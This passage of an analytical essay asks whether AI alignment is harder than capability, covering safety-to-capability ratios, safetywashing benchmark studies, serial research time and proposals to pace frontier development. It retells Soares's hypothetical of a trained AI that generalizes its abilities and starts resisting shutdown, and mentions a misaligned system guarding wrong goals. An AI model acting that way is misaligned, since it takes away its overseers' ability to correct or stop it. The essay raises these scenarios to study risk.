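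A peak can make an accurate long-run ratio dangerous to follow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technology needs no safety work until capability investment reaches 1,000, and from then on needs 600 units plus 2% of capability investment. The ratio is 0.62 at 1,000 and 0.08 at 10,000. A developer who spent 8% on safety throughout would have exactly enough at 10,000, but only 80 of the 620 units needed at 1,000.

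Cotton-Barratt therefore guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate on enough safety spending, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and where the asymptote lies. Spending enough should be fairly easy if safety never needs more than 0.1% of capability investment, but it would take very serious coordination if safety needed 1,000 times as much as capability.

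For AI, he argued on the blog *Strange Cities* that the highest risk probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as people have few ways to threaten humanity's survival, and by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, researchers will probably have good methods for aligning it. In between, AI might automate capability research much faster than safety research. He says he isn't very confident in this.

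More safety investment usually reduces a risk without eliminating it, so Cotton-Barratt also draws a set of contours, one for each level of risk that people might tolerate. Suppose that at a capability investment of 1,000, getting the risk down to 10% costs 100. If getting it down to 1% costs 150, the ratio rises only from 0.10 to 0.15. If it costs 2,000, the ratio rises from 0.10 to 2, and the tolerance we choose decides whether alignment counts as harder than capability. (These figures are invented.)

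Contours lie close together when more safety only requires more backup systems, and far apart when people have little idea how hard the problem is. Some of the spread therefore comes from ignorance, and better evidence could shrink it even if the technology stayed the same.

### Problems with the curve

Cotton-Barratt notes that cumulative investment includes both research and the cost of putting it into practice, so the curve depends on how much a developer spends on each. In the mixed case, suppose that a capability investment of 1,000 consists of 900 for research and 100 for running the system, and a safety investment of 70 consists of 50 for research and 20 for running. If the developer gains ten times as many customers, the running costs rise to 1,000 and 200, and the ratio becomes 250/1,900, or 0.13. The system is no more capable than before, but its capability investment is now 1,900,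 where the original curve gives a ratio of only 0.05. He expects the two kinds of spending to be fairly closely linked in practice, which would make the error smaller.

He also grants that capability and safety aren't really single numbers. A system for proving theorems and a system for breaking into computers might each cost 1,000 to build but would presumably need different amounts of safety work. That C therefore has no single S until we specify which abilities the system has. Switching to a new kind of AI could also make earlier safety investment less relevant.

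The requirement can even differ among one system's tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, specialized agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent cost ten times as much to run and handled 1% of tasks, it would raise the cost of those tasks by 900% but the total cost by only 9%. This approach works only if developers can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous.

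The order of the work is a more serious problem, because some safety work can't start until capable models exist, and some has to be done in successive steps that more money can't speed up. For AI, the curve also depends on the path of development. The safety investment required at later capability levels would be higher if capability research were automated first, and lower if safety research were. Cotton-Barratt's curve therefore gives a definite ratio for AI only when that path is specified.

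Work that belongs on both axes adds another complication. RLHF can make a system both safer and more capable, so using it to meet a safety requirement may also raise the requirement. Suppose a developer is D units of safety short, the marginal ratio is m, and each unit of safety work adds g units of capability, as in the linear spillover model. After x units of safety work, the requirement has grown by mgx. To catch up, the developer needs

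x = D + mgx, or x = D/(1 − mg).

For illustration, let D be 50 and g be 0.3. On a flat part of the curve, where m is 0.02, the developer needs 50.3 units, so the side effect hardly matters. On a steep part, where m is 2, it needs 125. If m is 4, mg is 1.2, so the developer falls further behind with every unit of work and would have to leave the extra capability unused or find safety work with a smaller side effect.

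### Measuring progress

A ratio of progress divides the alignment gained by the capability gained, so it requires a measure of results. Investment measures effort, and a lot of effort can produce little alignment. In 2023, OpenAI called for a higher ratio of safety progress to capability progress but didn't provide a measure of results.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) calculated ratios of this kind for models that plan physical tasks. Across 18 open models, the share of safe plans rose with model size 0.45 times as fast as the share of plans that could be carried out. A separate safety-awareness score rose only 0.17 times as fast as the share that could be carried out (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.34).

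The 0.17 is the better estimate of alignment progress. The share of safe plans was almost exactly the share of workable plans multiplied by the awareness score. If the awareness score stayed at 45% while the share of workable plans rose from 40% to 80%, the share of safe plans would rise from 18% to 36%. That would give a ratio of 0.45 even though awareness had not improved. The study likewise concluded that larger models looked safer because more of their plans worked.

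### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks have the same problem. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress. They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as math, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most between models. They used this combination, which explained 70.8% of the variation, as each model's capability score.

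They then compared the capability score with each safety benchmark, using the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the models. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. They adjusted the benchmarks so that a higher score was always safer. Some of the results are below.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
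|---|---|---|
| Conversations that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Questions for scalable oversight experiments | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Bias in decisions such as approving a loan | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
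| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. MT-Bench, which researchers use to measure alignment, had a higher correlation than that with capability.

This is good evidence against using MT-Bench as the numerator of the ratio, but much weaker evidence that alignment and capability are the same thing. MT-Bench gives high scores to answers that people would like, which is close to Task Reliability, the sense of "alignment" in which being better at tasks counts as being more aligned. MT-Bench doesn't show whether a model would pursue its own aims if it could get away with it. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the results, accepts that a benchmark with a high correlation might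 fail to capture the safety property it was meant to measure.

Whether a benchmark tracks capability can also depend on the choice of formula. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, but 20.1% when measured by RMS calibration error.

Suppose a town gets rain on half the days. One weather forecaster says 50% every day. Another says 90% on some days and 10% on the others, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, where lower is better. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and not knowing the answer, so a company could report a much better Brier score just by training a more knowledgeable model.

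### What a high correlation does to the ratio

Let A be a model's score on an alignment benchmark and C its capability score. Suppose that A = kC + e, where k is a constant and e is the part of the score that doesn't come from capability. Over any period, the ratio of progress is

ΔA/ΔC = k + Δe/ΔC.

If the two scores have a nearly perfect linear correlation, e hardly varies and the ratio is always about k. As long as that pattern holds, a company that stopped its alignment research would have the same ratio as one that doubled it. The value of k also depends on how the benchmark is scored. Marking it out of 1,000 instead of 100 would make the ratio ten times as large.

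Dividing each score by its standard deviation removes the arbitrary units, but the result still isn't a proper ratio. In a comment on the post by adamk and colleagues, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the slope of a regression line is closely related to the correlation, and on standardized scores the two are equal. If the correlation is 0.5, a model that is one standard deviation more capable is on average half a standard deviation more aligned, and a model that is one standard deviation more aligned is on average half a standard deviation more capable. If 0.5 were the ratio of alignment to capability, the reverse ratio would have to be 2. The standardized slope also can't exceed 1, so this method could never show alignment improving faster than capability. A Spearman correlation provides even less information, because it uses only the order of the models.

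Progress on a correlated benchmark can still be real, because more capable models may be better aligned in some respects. Someone who only wants to know how well a model behaves can use A as it stands, but we need Δe to find out what alignment research has contributed.

A correlation could also arise because companies that train larger models do more alignment training. Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which haven't had chat training, partly address this. Capability and TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation in these models, so alignment training can't explain most of that correlation.

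### Benchmark studies from 2025 and 2026

Later studies support the warning in *Safetywashing* but suggest that a single measure of alignment progress is harder to find. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with each other, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. In one bias test question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

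Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked models differently. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones. If a new model improves at the first and gets worse at the second, whether its alignment progress is positive or negative depends on how much weight each gets. They caution that weak agreement between benchmarks may reflect the variety of things "safety" covers, and doesn't prove the tests are badly made.

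Leaving out the benchmarks that track capability doesn't solve this. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data on nine benchmarks that had passed their test. Many of the benchmarks had very low correlations with each other, except for three jailbreak benchmarks. So there may be a different Δe for each kind of behavior.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the link with capability depends on the scoring rule and on which models researchers include. One of their benchmarks asks models to judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Its correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.76 under the official scoring rule, but 0.16 when the researchers scored only how often models recognized safe records. The latter correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models and fell as they added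 more. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, which is better than nine but still a small sample.

Differences between individual models are even less stable. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about applying human rights to people's lives, scores models separately on capability and on avoiding harm. Dividing one gain by the other gives these ratios.

| Models compared | Capability gain | Safety gain | Ratio |
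|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.71 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Whether larger models are better aligned can also change from one generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that in Google's Gemini 2.5 series the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, but in the 3.0 series Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models generally became safer with size up to a point, after which some helped too readily. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews such research and finds that some safety properties improve with scale, some get worse, and many are flat or mixed.

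Researchers disagree about which side of the ratio some scores belong on. Ren and colleagues treat Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, as an alignment benchmark. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses scores from the same site, now called LMArena, to measure general capability, and finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between those scores and its own measure of safety. A rise in a model's Arena score would therefore count as alignment progress in the first study and capability progress in the second.

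### Soares's objection

Even a well-measured ratio of progress may be a poor guide to which research is worth doing. Soares objects to defending a project on the grounds that it produces two units of alignment progress for every unit of capability progress. Such a ratio counts parallel and sequential work equally, and he thinks only sequential work is in short supply.

In his serial-time model, the project finishes all the parallel work, which is 90% of the alignment work, but shortens the remaining time by about 8%, from 26 years to 24. Its ratio is almost 12, yet it still does harm because the serial pieces need 25 years.

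The same project could do a lot of good under other conditions. Suppose AGI is 40 years away and only 20 people work on alignment. Without the project, they can do 800 of the 1,000 person-years of work before AGI arrives. With it, they have 38 years to do the remaining 100 person-years, and the 25-year pieces fit easily. So Soares is right that a high ratio doesn't make a project beneficial, but whether such a project does harm depends on whether alignment is short of people or of time.

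In the best reply to Soares's argument, a commenter asked what the same model would look like for building AGI. If capability work also has long sequential steps, those steps determine when AGI arrives, and research that speeds up only the parallel part of capability work wouldn't bring it any closer. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks AGI needs few or no such steps, in which case almost any capability progress could shorten the time left. Their disagreement would then be about how capability research works, which a ratio of total progress wouldn't show.

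The reply also suggests a better ratio, the serial time alignment still needs divided by the time left before AGI. In Soares's example, the project does harm by raising this ratio from 25/26 to 25/24, which is above 1, so alignment needs more time than is left.

Another commenter doubted that anyone can reliably pick out the sequential work in advance. Researchers may learn from parallel work which long steps are necessary. An experiment that uses up a few months of serial time could be worthwhile if it showed that one of the 25-year pieces wasn't needed.

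## Whether "harder" can be true without a single ratio

People who say that alignment is harder than capability usually don't give a ratio, and they may not need one. London has more people than Oxford under any reasonable boundaries, though the ratio depends on which boundaries we use. But Madrid has more people than Paris within the city limits, and fewer if we include the suburbs. The question is whether alignment is harder than capability under every reasonable measure of difficulty, or whether the order changes with the measure, as it does for Madrid and Paris.

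### The exchange under Ngo's post

During a 2023 debate about pausing AI development, Ngo argued in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* against giving up on technical alignment work, because people have often underestimated how much science would achieve. The commenter rhollerith replied that alignment and capability are two research programs running at once, that everyone dies if capability finishes first, and that capability is the easier technical problem. On this view, it is unclear why faster research should give anyone hope.

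Ngo answered, "You don't know that; nobody knows that." He thought that a few years before others achieved flight and nuclear energy, people like Lord Kelvin and Einstein would have called all sorts of other problems easier. He also said that the line between alignment and capabilities research helps individuals choose projects but is too blurry to organize a society around.

Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, told Ngo it was "almost certainly true" that alignment is harder, and that the lack of a clean separation doesn't change this. He argued that evolution probably didn't add much specialized circuitry between other great apes and humans, so getting AI past the threshold of general intelligence can't be that difficult. He also said alignment research seemed fairly underdeveloped.

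Ngo's historical examples suggest that the order of difficulty is unknown, while his objection about the blurry line suggests that it might be undefined. The examples are a good reason not to be confident, but they are all problems that people went on to solve. A list of problems that stayed hard, such as P versus NP, would give the opposite impression. And if people overestimate the difficulty of both alignment and capability, Gloor could still be right about the order.

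Gloor's point about evolution is at least about difficulty. The state of alignment research is weaker evidence, because a small field can be underdeveloped even if its problem is easy. He later added that there are more ways for alignment to be hard than for it to be easy. But that count depends on how we divide up the scenarios, and dividing one hard scenario into three doesn't make it more likely.

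Ngo then asked whether Gloor was almost certain that alignment isn't easy, for example that it takes more than AI debate and some rudimentary interpretability. Gloor said that it "depends on operationalizations". This is a slightly different question from whether alignment is harder than capability, because alignment could be easy and still be the harder of the two.

Gloor pointed out that solving alignment too early does no harm, while reaching advanced capabilities before solving alignment could be disastrous. He argued that unless we know alignment will be easier, it's needlessly risky to advance capabilities without an outsized benefit to alignment. Ngo didn't dispute this, so their disagreement about which problem is harder made little difference to the case for caution.

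### Testing an order without a number

Whether Gloor is right about separability depends on what makes "harder" true when there are several ratios. A reasonable test is that alignment is harder if the ratio is above 1 under every acceptable unit and every acceptable rule for dividing shared effort, and easier if it is always below 1. If the ratio is above 1 under some acceptable choices and below 1 under others, neither claim is true.

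In the earlier cost example, alignment alone cost 60, capability alone cost 100, and both together cost 130. All four ratios were below 1, so alignment was easier even though the ratio had no single value. Here is the same example with the cost of alignment alone raised from 60 to 90.

| Rule | Ratio if alignment alone costs 60 | Ratio if alignment alone costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone costs | 0.60 | 0.90 |
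| Add alignment last | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Add capability last | 0.86 | 2.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.53 | 0.86 |

Now the order depends on the rule. Three rules make alignment easier, but adding capability last makes it more than twice as hard.

Let a be the cost of alignment alone, c the cost of capability alone, and s the saving from pursuing both together. Adding alignment last gives the lowest ratio, (a − s)/c, and adding capability last gives the highest, a/(c − s). Both ratios are below 1 if s < c − a and above 1 if s < a − c, so all four rules agree on the order when the saving is smaller than the difference between the stand-alone costs. They agree in the original example, where the saving was 30 and the difference was 40, but not in the new one, where the saving is 60 and the difference is 10.

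This partly supports Gloor. Suppose alignment alone would take 300 units of effort, capability alone 100, and working on both would save 80. The ratio is 2.2 if we add alignment last and 15 if we add capability last, but alignment is harder under every rule. If alignment alone takes more than twice as much effort as capability alone, no amount of shared work can reverse the order, because the saving can't exceed the effort that capability alone would take. (This assumes that work on one goal doesn't make the other harder.) So imperfect separability doesn't affect which is harder if the difference is large enough, but Gloor didn't give any effort estimates that would show it is.

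Units are a bigger problem for him. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment needs 50 theorists for 30 years and capability needs 10,000 people for 5 years. Alignment takes six times as long but only 3% as many researcher-years, and the gap in money would probably be even wider, because capability work also needs a lot of chips. Alignment is harder in serial time and easier in labor and money, whatever rule we use for shared costs. If all of these units are acceptable, neither problem is harder overall.

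### Who decides which rules are acceptable

The test gives a definite answer more often if we accept fewer rules. If we accept the earlier argument that alignment alone has no meaningful cost, the only rule left is to add alignment last. That rule gives 0.30 in both columns of the table, so alignment is easier in both. But it is also the rule that makes alignment look easiest, and an AI company might like it for that reason.

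A specific decision can sometimes rule out the alternatives, as it does for a developer that is going to build a capable system anyway. Gloor's claim isn't tied to any particular decision, so there is no such basis for excluding a rule. To be "almost certainly true", the claim should hold under any rule that a reasonable critic might propose.

The answer can depend on how alignment is defined, as the exchange with rhollerith shows. By "the alignment program", rhollerith meant thinking hard about alignment without training large models, until most professional researchers agree on a design that is more likely to help people than to kill them. This definition excludes most of the work that serves both alignment and capability, so there is much less shared work to divide between them. But Ngo doubted that the world could solve alignment without AI experiments, and compared it to asking medieval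 theologians to work out physics without experiments. If he's right, alignment in rhollerith's sense is impossible, and it counts as harder than capability only because the definition excludes the experiments it needs. Rhollerith thought researchers could probably manage without new experiments, though it might take them longer.

Regulators may have to choose a rule even if researchers never agree on one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) discusses requiring AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research. According to the paper, regulators would probably find it very difficult to tell safety research from capabilities research, partly because companies know more about their own work than regulators do and partly because most research probably mixes the two.

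AI Futures Project's preferred solution is to make companies publish the results and most of the code from this research. A company that used its safety allocation for capabilities research would then supply all the compute but share the benefits with its rivals. AI Futures Project also suggests starting at around 5% of compute, low enough that the policy would be fine even if all of it effectively went to capabilities. This approach is sensible for a compute requirement because it doesn't depend on resolving the ambiguity, but Gloor and Ngo couldn't use it to determine whether alignment or capabilities is harder.

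### Whether relative difficulty matters

Another view is that we shouldn't compare the two difficulties at all. *To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty* starts from Yudkowsky's claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment once they start to generalize far. It accepts the claim but denies that this alone shows alignment to be extremely difficult.

Soares explains the claim with an imaginary team that trains AI systems in video games and other simulations. The systems follow instructions in English and let their operators shut them down, so the team concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes able to master fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering. Its ways of thinking still work there, because training on many different tasks leads to the same accurate ways of reasoning. But no comparable pressure brings its goals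 in line with what the team wants, and it starts to resist being shut down. His main analogy is evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes but produced people who invented condoms.

This claim compares how far a system's capability and alignment extend into new situations, not how much work each takes. Someone who moves abroad can still do arithmetic but may no longer know the traffic laws. Their arithmetic generalized further, even though it took years to learn and the new traffic laws might take an afternoon.

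Soares says he doesn't think alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He calls it "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", perhaps somewhat trickier than others because researchers probably have to master it before they have spent much time working with general AI. He is pessimistic mostly because he believes almost nobody is working on the hard parts.

The argument for absolute difficulty is that developers need a very well aligned system before its capabilities generalize far, because afterwards it may be too powerful to correct. Whether or not they have one, it doesn't matter how much further capabilities would generalize than alignment by default. The important question is how hard it is to build a system that robustly wants to stay aligned as it becomes more powerful. The post leans toward "extremely" hard, but says it has no strong argument for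 this. It is less sure what developers would need if they were building a system for one limited purpose.

A commenter thought the target might be easier to hit. A system that already has roughly the right goals would want to keep them, so it would use its growing abilities to find and fix its weaknesses. Its alignment would then improve along with its capability, if it started close enough to the right goals, in what the commenter called a "basin of attraction". A system that started outside the basin would protect the wrong goals just as well. The post's author agreed and thought the key question was how easy such a basin is to find. That question concerns the absolute difficulty of alignment, and it has an answer whether or not anyone can define a ratio.

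Absolute difficulty can matter more than which problem is harder. For example, in two hypothetical worlds, researchers can do 10 units of alignment work a year, and dangerous AI arrives in 20 years.

| | Alignment work needed | Capability work needed | Ratio | Alignment finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 100 | 50 | 2 | 10 years |
| World B | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 100 years |

Alignment is harder than capability in World A but still finishes ten years early. In World B, it is much easier than capability but finishes 80 years late.

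But the example also shows that absolute difficulty isn't enough on its own, because capability sets the deadline. If dangerous AI arrived in World A after 5 years instead of 20, alignment would be too late there as well. Gloor made a similar point, saying that people who are optimistic about alignment would probably lose their optimism if they had less than two years.

### Whether alignment will be ready in time

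We can ask whether adequate alignment will exist when a given capability arrives. If alignment is ready in year T_A and the capability arrives in year T_C, the answer depends on the gap T_C − T_A, which is positive if alignment comes first. This comparison doesn't require a ratio of difficulties. We also don't have to decide whether an RLHF run counts as an alignment cost or a capability cost, because the label doesn't change either date.

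In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith says that at each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure that the systems they build next won't destroy humanity. Each stage then has its own gap, and the smallest gap matters most.

The answer still depends on what counts as adequate. Soares is willing to call an AGI "safe" if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. AI Futures Project gives an example of a law limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month, which it notes is enormously high compared with the limits for aircraft. Alignment might meet one of these standards years before the other.

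*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses a gap of this kind. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that AI companies should slow their work on capabilities. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He also wanted the time for interpretability, testing and running the companies' operations better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He didn't have to claim that alignment is harder than capability, only that it may not be ready in time at the current pace.

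In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, says that a year or two is far too short and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI systems speeding up the safety research. Evidence could help settle this disagreement, because both are estimating a length of time. They may also have different standards in mind, since it should take longer to make a risk very small than to reduce it greatly.

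### When slowing capability also slows alignment

The gap is still defined when alignment and capability work are entangled, but the entanglement makes the effect of a slowdown harder to predict. Some alignment research depends on capable models, so delaying those models would delay that research too.

Suppose a slowdown delays the dangerous capability by d years and alignment by a fraction f of that. Alignment then gains d(1 − f) years relative to the capability. As an invented example, say alignment would be ready in 5 years and the capability would arrive in 4, so alignment would be a year late. A slowdown delays the capability by 2 years.

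| Share of the delay that also applies to alignment (f) | Capability arrives | Alignment is ready | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Year 6 | Year 4.5 | 1.5 years early |
| 0 | Year 6 | Year 5 | 1 year early |
| 0.5 | Year 6 | Year 6 | On time |
| 1 | Year 6 | Year 7 | 1 year late |

If f is 1, the slowdown only delays both dates. f can also be negative, because a slowdown may free people and chips for alignment work. Carlsmith notes that a company that drops out of the race could put more of its resources into safety, though it would fall behind the frontier.

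Amodei's view of earlier slowdown proposals implies that f used to be high. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls the models of 2026 an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he's right, f is now fairly low, because researchers have plenty to study even if the next models are late.

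This also suggests that it matters when the extra time comes. AI Futures Project argues that time is worth more late in a capability explosion, when the risk of going too fast is higher and smarter systems can help with alignment. It criticizes a fixed limit on AI research compute because most of the time gained would come earlier, at fairly low levels of capability. A pause can even reduce the time available later. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the worry that chips would keep improving during a pause and companies would make one big jump when it ended. Researchers would gain months with the weaker models but lose the chance to learn from the intermediate ones.

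The length of a slowdown also differs from the delay it causes. Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

The ideal slowdown would hold back capability without slowing alignment research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause but wants developers to slow down enough to stay safe. One of his proposals, quoted by Lifland, is that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

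As worded, the rule would let researchers use the new model for alignment immediately, which should keep f low. But someone would have to decide whether a given task improves alignment or capabilities. AI Futures Project made a similar proposal, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It would ideally exempt safety research, but would drop the exemption if companies could exploit it too easily. Alignment researchers would then have to wait for the new models too, and the slowdown would give them less extra time.
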